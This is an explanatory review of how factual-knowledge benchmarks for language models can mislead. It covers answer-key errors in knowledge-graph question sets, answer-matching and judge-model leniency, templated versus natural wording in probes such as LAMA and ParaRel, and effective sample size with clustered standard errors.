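Zhang and colleagues audited 16 published sets of questions about knowledge graphs. They sampled 300 items from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), 100 from WebQSP and 60 from most of the others, about 1,180 in all. Two annotators checked each item and settled disagreements by discussion. They looked at whether the answer was correct, whether the question was clear and, where there was one, whether the query matched the question. On average, 57% of the items were factually correct. Some of the results, with the way each set was made, are:

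| Question set | Where the questions came from | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | Trivia questions matched to triples, then checked by people | 98.7% |
| Compositional Freebase Questions | Rules | 71.7% |
| KQA Pro | Programs, reworded by crowdworkers | 66.7% |
| WebQSP | Search-engine suggestions, answers annotated by people | 52.0% |
| CWQ | Programs that extended WebQSP, reworded by crowdworkers | 49.3% |
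| Dynamic-KGQA | A language model, from parts of a graph | 45.0% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | Templates, reworded by crowdworkers | 38.3% |
| GrailQA | Programs, worded by experts, reworded by crowdworkers | 30.0% |

With a sample of 60, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so small differences in the table mean little. The average covers a mix of methods, not just templated tests. Rules alone did fairly well, but 17 of the 60 questions they produced were still wrong. The cleanest set consists of trivia questions written by people, and it is also easy, since GPT-4o answered 90% of it without access to the graph.

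Some of the wrong answers don't fit the question, such as "2005" for where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others are outdated, such as Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019, as the current creative director of Chanel. Still others are incomplete, such as an answer key that lists the lion but not the unicorn as a supporter of the British coat of arms. Some questions are also faulty. "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" has no factual answer, and CWQ contains a question about the editions of "Notes from My Travels 's husband", apparently because a program joined the phrases.

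The paper does not give separate totals for errors from the graph, from rewriting and from age. Age must matter, since many of the sets depend on Freebase, which stopped receiving updates in 2016. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates questions that combine lookups with arithmetic, gives a clearer breakdown. Of the roughly 86 errors its annotators found, 35% came from stale or incorrect graph data, mostly company figures that change every quarter. Another 28% came from descriptions that fit more than one entity, and 22% from a language model inventing something while extracting facts or writing the question. A test about slower-changing facts would presumably have fewer errors from graph data.

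An error rate also depends on how strict the auditors are. *SALUS* (2026) reviews audits of BIRD, a set of database questions whose answer key also comes from queries. One audit found errors in 6.91% of BIRD's development set, and another, done by hand, found errors in 50.1%. Zhang and colleagues also made at least one mistake, describing the House of Savoy as an individual in one of their diagnoses. The 57% figure is therefore best read as evidence that errors are common rather than as a precise rate.

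### A query for every question

Zhang and colleagues' fix, KGQAGen, uses a language model to write the questions and a query to check the answers. It starts from an entity in Wikidata and samples about 15 of its neighbours. GPT-4.1 decides whether the resulting triples can support a question of at least two steps, and if not, which entities to explore next. Once they can, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answers, the list of supporting triples and a query. KGQAGen runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the item if the result matches the answers. If it doesn't match, a smaller model revises the query up to three times, and KGQAGen discards the item if there is still no match.

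Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 were kept. Annotators found 289 of a sample of 300 correct (96.3%). Each question is stored with its query, so an evaluator can rerun all the queries when Wikidata changes and catch outdated answers.

The check establishes only that the query returns the answers, not that it means the same as the question. Of the 11 remaining faults, only two came from Wikidata. Two questions gave away their own answers, and the other seven had relations that didn't exist or didn't fit, or an incomplete list of answers. One question asks for an artist but lists a painting as the correct answer. The revision step may hide mismatches, because it changes the query until it returns the answers that the first model chose. The main text requires identical sets of answers, but the appendix describes a check for overlap, so it is unclear how strict the match was.

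A grammar like PhantomWiki's has an advantage here because a person can check each of its rules once. KGQAGen creates a new pairing of question and query each time, and each pairing may contain a different error.

### Keys extracted from finished text

Other test makers start with the text and extract the answers afterwards. One example is LoCoMo, a widely used test of an assistant's memory for long conversations. Language-model agents wrote its dialogues from personas and event graphs, and people then checked and edited them, according to *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs compared the answer key with the conversations and listed 99 wrong answers among 1,540 questions (6.4%), so a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%.

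Penfield's audit of LoCoMo found 99 errors. One answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation contains only "this beauty" and a picture captioned "a red sports car". The model name comes from the search terms an annotator used to find the photo. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". In 24 questions, the answer key has the wrong speaker for a statement. Penfield is developing a memory product, so it has an interest in the result, but it published all the errors along with its scripts. Spencer says an open issue on LoCoMo's repository supports the audit.

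These errors are easier to avoid when the facts come first, because the program has a record of who said what and can calculate dates from a calendar. Spencer's generator starts from facts, though when a language model writes the text, an extra step is needed to confirm that it still states each fact. Starting from triples doesn't guarantee a better key, since LoCoMo's error rate is much lower than the average in Zhang and colleagues' audit. The two audits aren't directly comparable, however, because Penfield Labs checked answers against a fixed text and Zhang and colleagues checked them against a world that had changed. Generating the text and the key from the same facts protects a test that supplies its own documents.

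### Recognising a correct answer

Even when the key is perfect, exact matching can reject a correct answer because it is written differently. It rejects "Australian dollar" if the key has "AUD", and "Mobile, Alabama" if the key has "Mobile". Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the key was "$5". In a forum post, *Ground Truth (ans_full) and Auto Eavluation*, contest participants complained that an automatic grader rejected "1957" as the year of Chuck Berry's first album because the key was a full sentence.

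The HalluHunter experiments show how much the choice of matcher can matter. Three annotators marked 500 model answers by hand and judged 262 right and 238 wrong. The researchers then compared five automatic methods with these labels. They report precision and recall, from which one can work out the number of mistakes and the accuracy that each method would have reported:

| Method | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy reported |
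|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shared words | 148 | 0 | 22.8% |
| Number of differing characters | 89 | 2 | 35.0% |
| Similarity of word vectors | 81 | 21 | 40.4% |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 65 | 5 | 40.4% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0 | 82 | 68.8% |

None of the methods came within ten points of the true accuracy, 52.4%, and their results on the same answers differed by up to 46 points.

If a matcher's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them. Suppose it rejects a share *a* of right answers and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of *r* then has a measured accuracy of

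*m* = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*b*

HalluHunter uses the sentence vectors, for which *a* is about 0.25 and *b* about 0.02. The nine models it tested averaged 37.4% on open questions. If the matcher made errors at the same rates on those questions, the true average was about 48%.

A common compromise is to use exact matching first and ask a judge model only about the answers that fail. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on their new questions rose from 47.4% to 57.0%. The judge can only raise a score because it never checks answers that have already passed, and some of the increase may come from wrong answers it accepted. Penfield Labs tested the same judge model on LoCoMo with deliberately wrong answers that stayed on topic, and it accepted 62.81% of them. It rejected about 89% of wrong names and dates but accepted most vague answers. Stronger judges should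 do better, but evaluators can only confirm this by testing them with deliberately wrong answers.

Answers with only one reasonable form avoid much of this, but partial names still need a rule. If the correct answer is "Lise Brell", whole-name matching gives no credit for "Lise", although the Brell world has only one Lise. Word-level matching gives "Lise" an F1 of 2/3, but it also gives "Oren Brell", a different person, 1/2 for the shared surname. Because families share surnames, whole-name matching is safer if the instructions ask for full names.

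## Do templated questions measure the same thing as natural ones?

Even with a correct answer key and reliable answer matching, a templated test can misjudge a model, because the model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded naturally. Petroni and colleagues faced this problem when they built LAMA in 2019, and argued that an awkward template can only lower a model's score, so the score can still serve as a minimum estimate of what the model knows.

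### The lower-bound argument

The main part of LAMA covers 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [object].", and replaced the object with a blank. Each model ranked about 21,000 words by how well they filled the blank, and the researchers counted it as knowing the fact if the correct word came first.

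When a test uses one template per relation, an awkward wording can lower a model's score on every fact of that kind. The best model in the study was BERT-large, which Google had trained in 2018 to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and books. Its top answer for "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" was "dogs", but the answer key had "dog". For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", its top answer was "Manila", but the key had "Philippines". The model might have given the expected answers if the questions had been plainer.

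For some relations, Petroni and colleagues had found some wordings that worked better than the one they used and some that worked worse. They concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. Let *K* be the set of facts the model knows and *C*ₜ the set it gets right with template *t*. If the model answers correctly only when it knows the fact, then *C*ₜ is a subset of *K* for every template, so no template can overstate the model's knowledge.

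They supported this with a comparison to ordinary databases. If a database stores the relation "works-For", a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing, yet people still measure the database's accuracy using the stored name. The comparison is a little generous to templates, because a database user can look up the right name, while someone talking to a language model has no list of approved wordings.

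### Right answers without knowledge

A model can fill a blank correctly without having learned anything about the subject, for instance by always giving the most common object for the relation. Petroni and colleagues calculated that this strategy would score 22.0% on all 41 relations together, compared with 32.3% for BERT-large.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the facts and gives the commonest object for the rest, which is right a share *g* of the time. Its score is then

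*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published scores. All the figures are percentages, except the number of facts.

| Kind of relation | Facts | Always the commonest object | BERT-large | BERT-large, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to one, such as "capital of" | 937 | 1.8 | 74.5 | 74 |
| Many to one, such as "born in" | 20,006 | 23.9 | 34.2 | 14 |
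| Many to many, such as "has diplomatic relations with" | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 3 |
| All | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 | 13 |

The correction is harsh because it assumes the model knows the most common object in the test and falls back on it every time. Even so, guessing can't explain the result on one-to-one relations, but on many-to-many relations BERT-large hardly beat a rule that always gives the same word.

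Names can also give clues to the answer. BERT-large's top five answers for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. The correct answer is Florence, but the model may have relied mostly on the name sounding Italian. Safavi and Koutra's review describes several studies in which BERT guessed answers from shallow cues in the wording or from quirks of the test.

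Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured how much such clues can help a model. They had small language models pick the object of a fact from five candidates. Their English model chose correctly 68.8% of the time when the four wrong candidates were random objects of the same relation, but only 55.2% of the time when they were close to the right one, such as other large cities in the same country. The facts and templates were the same, so the 13.6-point difference came from how easy the wrong answers were to rule out.

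The lower-bound argument also gives researchers a reason to search for better templates, since a higher score would mean a tighter bound. They used automatic methods that adjust a prompt until the model gets more answers right, and scores on LAMA's facts rose. Safavi and Koutra report that some of these prompts are ungrammatical or unintelligible, and that the search can fit a prompt to the distribution of answers. If many people in the data were born in London, a prompt that makes the model more likely to answer "London" will raise the score without uncovering any knowledge.

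Choosing the best of several handwritten templates has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an evaluator tries five templates on 100 facts each, and every template would score 50% in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 56% on average, by luck alone. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the template on one set of facts and reporting its score on another.

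A closed-book score from a template is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model knows. Bad wording lowers the score, while guessing and tuning raise it, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which effect was larger.

### One fact in several wordings

An obvious improvement is to ask for each fact in more than one wording. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, which has 328 wordings for 38 of LAMA's relations, with two to 20 for each. They started from the original templates and added paraphrases that they took from an earlier automatic collection and Wikipedia sentences or wrote themselves. Graduate students who checked a sample agreed 95.5% of the time that a new wording meant the same as the original.

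Models often gave different answers to wordings that a person would treat as equivalent. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but it chose Madagascar for "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" and Luxembourg for "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person".

How such a model scores depends on how the evaluator combines the answers. Suppose a model completes five sentences about the birthplace of Dante, who was born in Florence, like this:

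| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Dante was born in ___. | Florence |
| Dante is native to ___. | Rome |
| The birthplace of Dante is ___. | Florence |
| Dante is a ___-born poet. | Florence |
| Dante originally came from ___. | Ravenna |

Three of the five answers are right, and there are at least four defensible ways to score them:

| Scoring rule | Score for this fact |
|---|---|
| Single template | 1 with the first wording, 0 with the second |
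| Mean over wordings | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Any wording right | 1 |
| All wordings right | 0 |

Elazar and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, right or wrong. Five wordings make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The three "Florence" answers form three matching pairs and the other seven pairs don't match, so the consistency is 30%.

Across all of ParaRel, the choice of rule more than doubled BERT-large's score. The table compares BERT-large with a rule that always gives the most common object. Elazar and colleagues had each model choose only among the objects that occur with the relation, which is one reason BERT-large scored higher on ParaRel than on LAMA.

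| Measure (%) | BERT-large | Always the commonest object |
|---|---|---|
| Original LAMA template right | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| At least one wording right | 65.7 | 23.2 |
| All wordings right | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Pairs of wordings with the same answer | 61.1 | 100 |

Counting a fact as known if the model gets at least one wording right gives a guessing model many chances, though it looks like a natural way to tighten Petroni and colleagues' lower bound. If a model guesses at random among ten candidates, independently for each wording, it gets at least one of *n* wordings right with probability 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 57% for eight wordings. BERT-large's guesses weren't independent across wordings, but they did vary. On the facts it got wrong in every wording, two wordings led to the same wrong answer only about half the time.

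Requiring a correct answer for every wording removes most lucky guesses, but not those that stay the same across wordings. A rule that always gives the most common object answers every wording the same way, so it scores 23.1% by this measure too, only about six points below BERT-large. RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type, scored 16.4%, below the rule. The mean is easier to interpret than either extreme because it estimates how often the model would be right on a wording picked at random from the list. How much that matters depends on whether the list resembles what people write.

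BERT-large's consistency also varied a lot by relation. It was 92% for "capital of" and 44% for "owned by", so one well-chosen template may be enough for some relations and badly misleading for others. Even when two wordings had the same main words and grammatical structure, and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers in about a fifth of cases.

### Templates against sentences from Wikipedia

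ParaRel compares one short artificial sentence with another. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, compared templates with text that people had written. They tested 16 fill-in-the-blank models, all from 2021 or earlier, on ten sets of facts. Two of the sets, T-REx (the Wikidata part of LAMA) and Google-RE (births and deaths), come in parallel versions, so that each templated sentence has a counterpart in Wikipedia that states the same fact. Here are some pairs from Google-RE, in which the blank is a year:

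| Template | Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Dennis B. Sullivan (born ___) | Sullivan was born in Chippewa Falls Wisconsin in ___ |
| Tan Jiexi (born ___) | Tan Jiexi (born December 2, ___ in Shenzhen, China), is a Chinese singer-songwriter |
| Tasos Neroutsos (born ___) | Neroutsos was born in Athens in ___ to a wealthy family |

The models did much better on the Wikipedia sentences than on the templates. Averaged over the 16 models, the share of facts for which the right answer came first fell from 0.21 on natural sentences to 0.11 on templates for T-REx, and from 0.094 to 0.025 for Google-RE. Shaier and colleagues report the largest drop for BERT-large on T-REx, from 0.72 to 0.30, but their results table gives 0.56 on natural sentences, which would make the drop 26 points instead of 42. The averages agree with the tables, so they are safer to rely on.

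The order of the models changed as well. On Google-RE, Bioformer, a model for biomedical text, was 7th of 16 on natural sentences and 15th on templates, while RoBERTa-base moved from 12th to 7th. These changes are weaker evidence than they seem because the scores at the bottom of the templated list are tiny. The last three models, including Bioformer, all scored 0.00098, or about six right answers out of 6,110. BERT-large came first on both versions, and the five best models for general text were roughly the same. On this evidence, an evaluator could have used either version to find the best model, but the choice would have affected comparisons between mediocre models and estimates of how much any model knew.

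Models also gave less varied answers to templates. Shaier and colleagues counted the different answers each model gave across a whole set of facts and found fewer with templates than with natural sentences. For ALBERT-large, another BERT-like model, the number fell by more than half. Every templated question about a birth year has the same words around the blank, so a model that relies on those words will keep producing the same few answers. When those answers are the most common objects, the model can seem to know facts that it is only guessing.

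The comparison doesn't show that unnatural wording hides half of what a model knows, because the natural sentences also differ from the templates in two other ways. First, they give more information. The template about Tan Jiexi contains a name and the word "born", while the Wikipedia sentence adds a birthday, a birthplace and a profession. A model that has never heard of Tan Jiexi can still reason that a Chinese singer-songwriter with a Wikipedia article was probably born in the second half of the twentieth century. Models may therefore score higher on natural sentences partly because they can guess better.

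The second difference is wording contamination. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT were all trained on text that included Wikipedia, so their training data may have contained the exact test sentences, including the answers. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues tried masking words in real Wikipedia sentences and noted that this partly tests whether a model can recall its training data.

Bioformer's developers trained it only on biomedical papers, so it can't have memorised Wikipedia. It still scored higher on T-REx's natural sentences (0.14) than on the templates (0.093), so its gap must come from the extra clues or the wording. BERT-large had a larger gap, scoring 0.56 on the natural sentences and 0.30 on the templates according to the table. Memorised sentences may explain some of the difference between the two models' gaps, though Bioformer also knew far less to begin with.

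Shaier and colleagues also tested models on natural sentences about chemicals and genes, taken from biomedical abstracts submitted after December 2021 so that they could not have been in any model's training data. Models averaged 0.18 on the chemicals and 0.12 on the genes, against 0.011 and 0.002 on two templated sets of biomedical facts. Natural sentences can therefore produce higher scores even when models haven't memorised the wording. However, the natural and templated sets covered different facts, so the comparison doesn't show how much a template lowers the score on a given fact.

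Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural sentences give a higher lower bound on how much a model knows and measure it better. As before, this assumes that a model answers correctly only if it knows the fact. If the extra clues help a model to guess, the higher score isn't a bound on its knowledge. A cleaner experiment would give both versions the same clues, by trimming the Wikipedia sentence or adding the clues to the template, and would use sentences published after the models' training. An evaluator could also have a language model reword the templates, but this might change the facts.

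### Newer and larger models

The models in these studies only fill in blanks, while current models answer questions and follow instructions, so wording might affect them less. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023) tested 12 larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 931 facts about which country a place is in. They wrote each fact as a sentence to complete, a question to answer, and a statement to judge as true or false, with seven paraphrases of each format. The table gives percentage scores for four of the models.

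| Model | Completes the sentence | Answers the question | Accepts the true statement | Rejects a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-30b-instruct | 67.9 | 87.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 |
| Vicuna-7b | 34.9 | 73.3 | 91.2 | 85.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 51.5 | 31.0 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| BLOOMZ-1b1 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

Vicuna-7b got more than twice as many facts right when answering questions as when completing sentences. This fits its training, since its developers tuned it to respond to users, who don't normally send unfinished sentences. But Flan-T5-XXL, also tuned on instructions, did better with sentences, ranking second of the 12 models at completing them and ninth at answering questions. BLOOMZ-1b1 called nearly every statement false, so it scored very well on the false ones. Testing in a single format would have given a misleading impression of most of these models.

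More recently, Oji and colleagues tested small models, with 572 million parameters, that learned English, Persian or both. They wrote five templates per relation for 500 facts in Persian and used five existing templates per relation for English. Every fact appeared in all five wordings, so differences between wordings can't come from differences between facts. Their main text reports that accuracy varied by at most 5.2 points between templates, which seems small.

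According to their appendix, however, the 5.2 is a standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, and not the distance between the best and the worst template. Five scores with a standard deviation of 5.2 must span at least 9.5 points, because the standard deviation of five scores is at most about 0.55 times their range, which happens when two are at one end and three at the other. The 5.2 is the worst case in the study. For most of their models the standard deviation was between one and four points, and their main conclusions don't depend on one template.

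Changing the format affected accuracy more than changing the wording. When Oji and colleagues replaced the Persian statements with questions and answers, their main bilingual model's accuracy on Persian facts fell from 46.2% to 36.4%. Its accuracy on English facts barely changed (49.5% and 50.6%), so a format's effect in one language may not carry over to another.

The switch also reversed the order of two models that the study was designed to compare. For one model, the researchers deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of a test fact from the training data. For the other, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones about the same subject. With statements, the model without the neutral sentences led by 31.2% to 28.2%, and the main text concludes that the neutral sentences did harm. With questions, the other model led by 31.1% to 28.2%. The appendix reports the reversal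 but also describes the findings as robust to the format, which is not true of this comparison.

Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) tested stronger models in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*. They turned a World Health Organization handbook on childhood illness into a graph with more than 300 links between conditions, symptoms, treatments, follow-up times and levels of severity. A physician on the team built it by hand because automatic tools couldn't read the handbook's flowcharts. A program then generated 432 multiple-choice questions from four templates per question type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both scored 72%.

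Accuracy differed widely between templates. The five models in the study scored between 14% and 57% on "When should a [age] old child with [condition] return for follow-up?" and between 50% and 90% on one of the templates about symptoms. Lundin and colleagues conclude that phrasing affects performance regardless of the medical relationship in the question.

The study's design doesn't support that conclusion, because the templates seem to have covered different facts. The test has 130 questions about treatments, 37 about severity, 29 about follow-up, 118 that go from a condition to a symptom and 118 that go from a symptom to a condition. If the 118 symptom links appear once in each direction and every other link appears once, the test covers 314 links, the same number as in the graph. Each question would then have used only one of its four possible templates.

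On that reading, the 29 follow-up questions work out to about seven per template. The scores fit, since 14% is one right answer out of seven and 57% is four. The worst and best models on that template were three questions apart, and random guessing among four options would get one or two right. All five models did badly on it, but they were all tested on the same seven facts, and a few hard ones would be enough to explain the low scores.

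The wide variation in this test is therefore not good evidence that strong models are sensitive to wording, and it isn't evidence that they are robust either. Putting every question in all four of its templates would be an easy fix. The program could generate the 1,728 questions this requires without any more expert time, but they would repeat the same facts, so the evaluator couldn't count them as independent pieces of evidence.

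### What a score says about ordinary use

Even if a model's score didn't depend on the wording of the questions, it might be weak evidence of how well the model would serve its users. In psychology, a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. A templated test can have high validity for a narrow claim, such as "this model can follow three family relations through 500 articles", and low validity for a broad one, such as "this model answers questions about documents well".

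Few benchmark makers check this directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed ones. The makers of 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, but only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Many other benchmarks therefore share this weakness with templated tests, though it is more visible in templated ones.

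Results on templated questions may not carry over to natural ones, partly because the two are sampled differently. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, where the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. A generator that walks through a graph has a similar bias, because it samples questions the graph can answer rather than questions people ask. PhantomWiki's grammar can produce a question about the brother of the friend of the person whose hobby is chess, which is useful for counting reasoning steps but isn't something anyone would want to know. A parent might sensibly type "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?", which Zhang and colleagues counted as faulty in their audit, but no query on a graph can compute its answer.

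The test of the childhood guidelines has the same mixture. One question, which a health worker would have no reason to ask, is how to classify a child with "Very Severe Disease", with "severe" among the options. Other questions are close to real ones, because a health worker who sees a child with convulsions needs to know which condition that suggests. All five models scored higher on questions from symptom to condition than on the reverse (80.5% against 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6). Both sets of questions probably covered the same links, so the models may be better at the questions that occur in practice. But the gaps are within the margin of error for most of the models, and the wrong options also differed.

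Real questions also arrive with other text around them, such as earlier messages or something the user half remembers. Wang and colleagues simulated this crudely by putting the name of a wrong but related country before the question, as in "England. Which country is the location of Cunter?", where the right answer is Switzerland. Vicuna-7b's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 16.7%. A test that presents each fact in a sentence by itself can't detect this failure, although an evaluator could easily add such distractions to the templates.

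Lundin and colleagues compare their questions to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for each part of a program. A question about one link in the graph checks one piece of knowledge. A chain from symptom to condition to treatment is closer to an integration test, which checks that the parts work together. The analogy is a sensible guide to what templated scores are good for. Failing a unit test is a good reason to investigate, and the tests are easy enough to rerun after every change, but passing them all doesn't show that a program does what its users need. Lundin and colleagues suggest replacing a model when its score on critical types of question falls below a threshold.

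A failure on a templated question is harder to interpret than a failed unit test. When a unit test fails, the programmer knows that the code gave the wrong result for that input. When a model misses a templated question, the cause may be a gap in its knowledge or the wording of the question, and the evaluator has to rephrase the question to find out. A correct answer is also weaker evidence than a passed unit test. A program that passes will normally handle the same input in the same way when a customer enters it, but people using a language model will almost never word their questions as the template does.

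Evaluators can check how far a templated score carries over by running the same models on natural questions about the same kind of task and seeing whether the two tests rank the models similarly. This checks convergent validity, meaning that two tests of the same thing should agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and in a joint analysis a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The clearest divide was between benchmarks that used a judge model and those that didn't. When the researchers reduced format to that distinction, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

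Desai and colleagues compared question formats rather than templated and natural text, but their result affects how to check whether the two kinds of text measure the same thing. If a templated test with short, exactly matched answers ranks models in the same order as a multiple-choice exam, the agreement may only reflect the format. Agreement with a test that uses open-ended questions from real users and has a judge mark the answers would be more convincing. Desai and colleagues published all their scores, so the maker of a new templated test could run it on some of the same models and make both comparisons without having to collect the rest of the data.

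## How much independent evidence does a templated test contain?

An extra question adds evidence only to the extent that it differs from the questions already in the test. Templated questions have very similar forms, even though their facts vary widely. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed included synthetic examples to increase their size, while only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

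### Many worlds, few kinds of question

In a PhantomWiki world, any two people are either friends or not. A world of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) possible friendship graphs. For 50 people, that is 1,225 pairs and 2^1225 graphs, a number with 369 digits.

The generator would almost never produce most of these graphs, because in a typical one everybody has about 25 friends. A fairer measure is the entropy of the random choice, meaning the number of fair coin flips that would contain as much randomness. Suppose people have three friends on average. Each pair are then friends with probability *p* = 3/49, and the entropy per pair is

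−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.332 bits

The 1,225 pairs together carry about 407 bits. The chance that two separately generated worlds have the same friendships is about 1 in 10^65, even before counting families, jobs and hobbies.

Every world gets the same question templates, so they add no randomness. At the depth limit of 20 that Gong and colleagues used, 17 of the 50 templates begin "Who is", 16 begin "What is" and 17 begin "How many". Each extra level of depth adds about three templates, one of each kind, so doubling the depth to 40 would give about 110. Doubling the population from 50 to 100 would raise the number of pairs from 1,225 to 4,950, and the number of possible graphs from 2^1225 to 2^4950.

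### The effective sample size

A model's answers to questions from one template tend to be right or wrong together. A model that answers "How many friends does the brother of David have?" with a list of names instead of a number will probably do the same on every question from that template. The tenth such failure adds little to what the evaluator learned from the first.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between the scores of two questions from the same template. Suppose a test has *n* questions, *m* from each template, and each score has variance σ². If questions from different templates are uncorrelated, the total score on one template has the variance

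*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The first term comes from the questions themselves and the second from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of them. Adding up the *n*/*m* templates and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average score:

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With independent questions it would be σ²/*n*. The test is therefore as precise as one with

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

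independent questions, and *n*ₑ is its effective sample size. The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where people from the same village or household tend to give similar answers.

A PhantomWiki test has 500 questions, ten from each of 50 templates. If ρ, the correlation between results on questions from the same template, is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the test gives about as much evidence as 179 independent questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) rises from 2.2 percentage points to 3.7.

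Writing more questions from the same templates soon stops helping:

| Questions per template | Total questions | Effective size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 179 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 240 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 249 | 3.2 |

As *m* grows, the effective size approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, here 50/0.2 = 250, but never exceeds it. A test with 100 templates and only five questions from each would have a larger effective size, 278. The same limit applies when an evaluator asks a model the same question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item several times. For the model with the most correlated ratings, increasing the number of ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

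The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but a measured case comes close to it. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment into multiple-choice questions, of which 5,180, about 44 per rule, ask for the right repair or inspection. Confidence intervals were 3.2 times as wide when each rule counted as one observation as when each question did. The difference between the two best models was not statistically significant by either method (*p* = 0.15 by question and 0.51 by rule).

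De Silva and colleagues report a correlation of 0.896 within rules and conclude that the 5,180 questions provide as much evidence as about 130 independent ones. Their other figures don't fit this. With so high a correlation, a model would get almost every rule either completely right or completely wrong, but that happened for only 7.3% of rule-model pairs. Their confidence intervals are 3.2 times as wide as intervals that treat the questions as independent, which implies a design effect of about 10. That gives a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective size of about 500 questions, still only a tenth of the nominal size.

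An evaluator doesn't have to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which come directly from the scores. For each template *c*, the evaluator adds up how far each score lies from the overall average and calls the total *D*꜀. Then

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ *D*꜀²)

If the deviations within a template cancel out, the totals are small and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If they all point the same way, the totals are large and the clustered error exceeds the ordinary one. Miller found that, on two sets of reading questions clustered by passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP but only 1.10 times for RACE-H. The size of the correction can only be calculated from item-level scores.

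*GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the formula, because the clustered error tends to come out too small with fewer. PhantomWiki, with 50 templates, only just meets that minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that neither ordinary nor clustered intervals contained the true value as often as they should when there was little data, and it recommends Bayesian intervals for small clustered tests. Another option is to resample whole templates at random many times and see how much the score varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for clusters of any kind.

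### When the correction is needed

Whether to correct for templates depends on the claim. If the claim is about how well a model answers questions about families and friends in any wording, the 50 templates are a sample, and a different 50 might have given a different score. If the claim is about just these 50 templates, the only random variation comes from which names and relations fill the slots. The standard error in the example is then about 2.0 points, slightly less than the ordinary formula gives.

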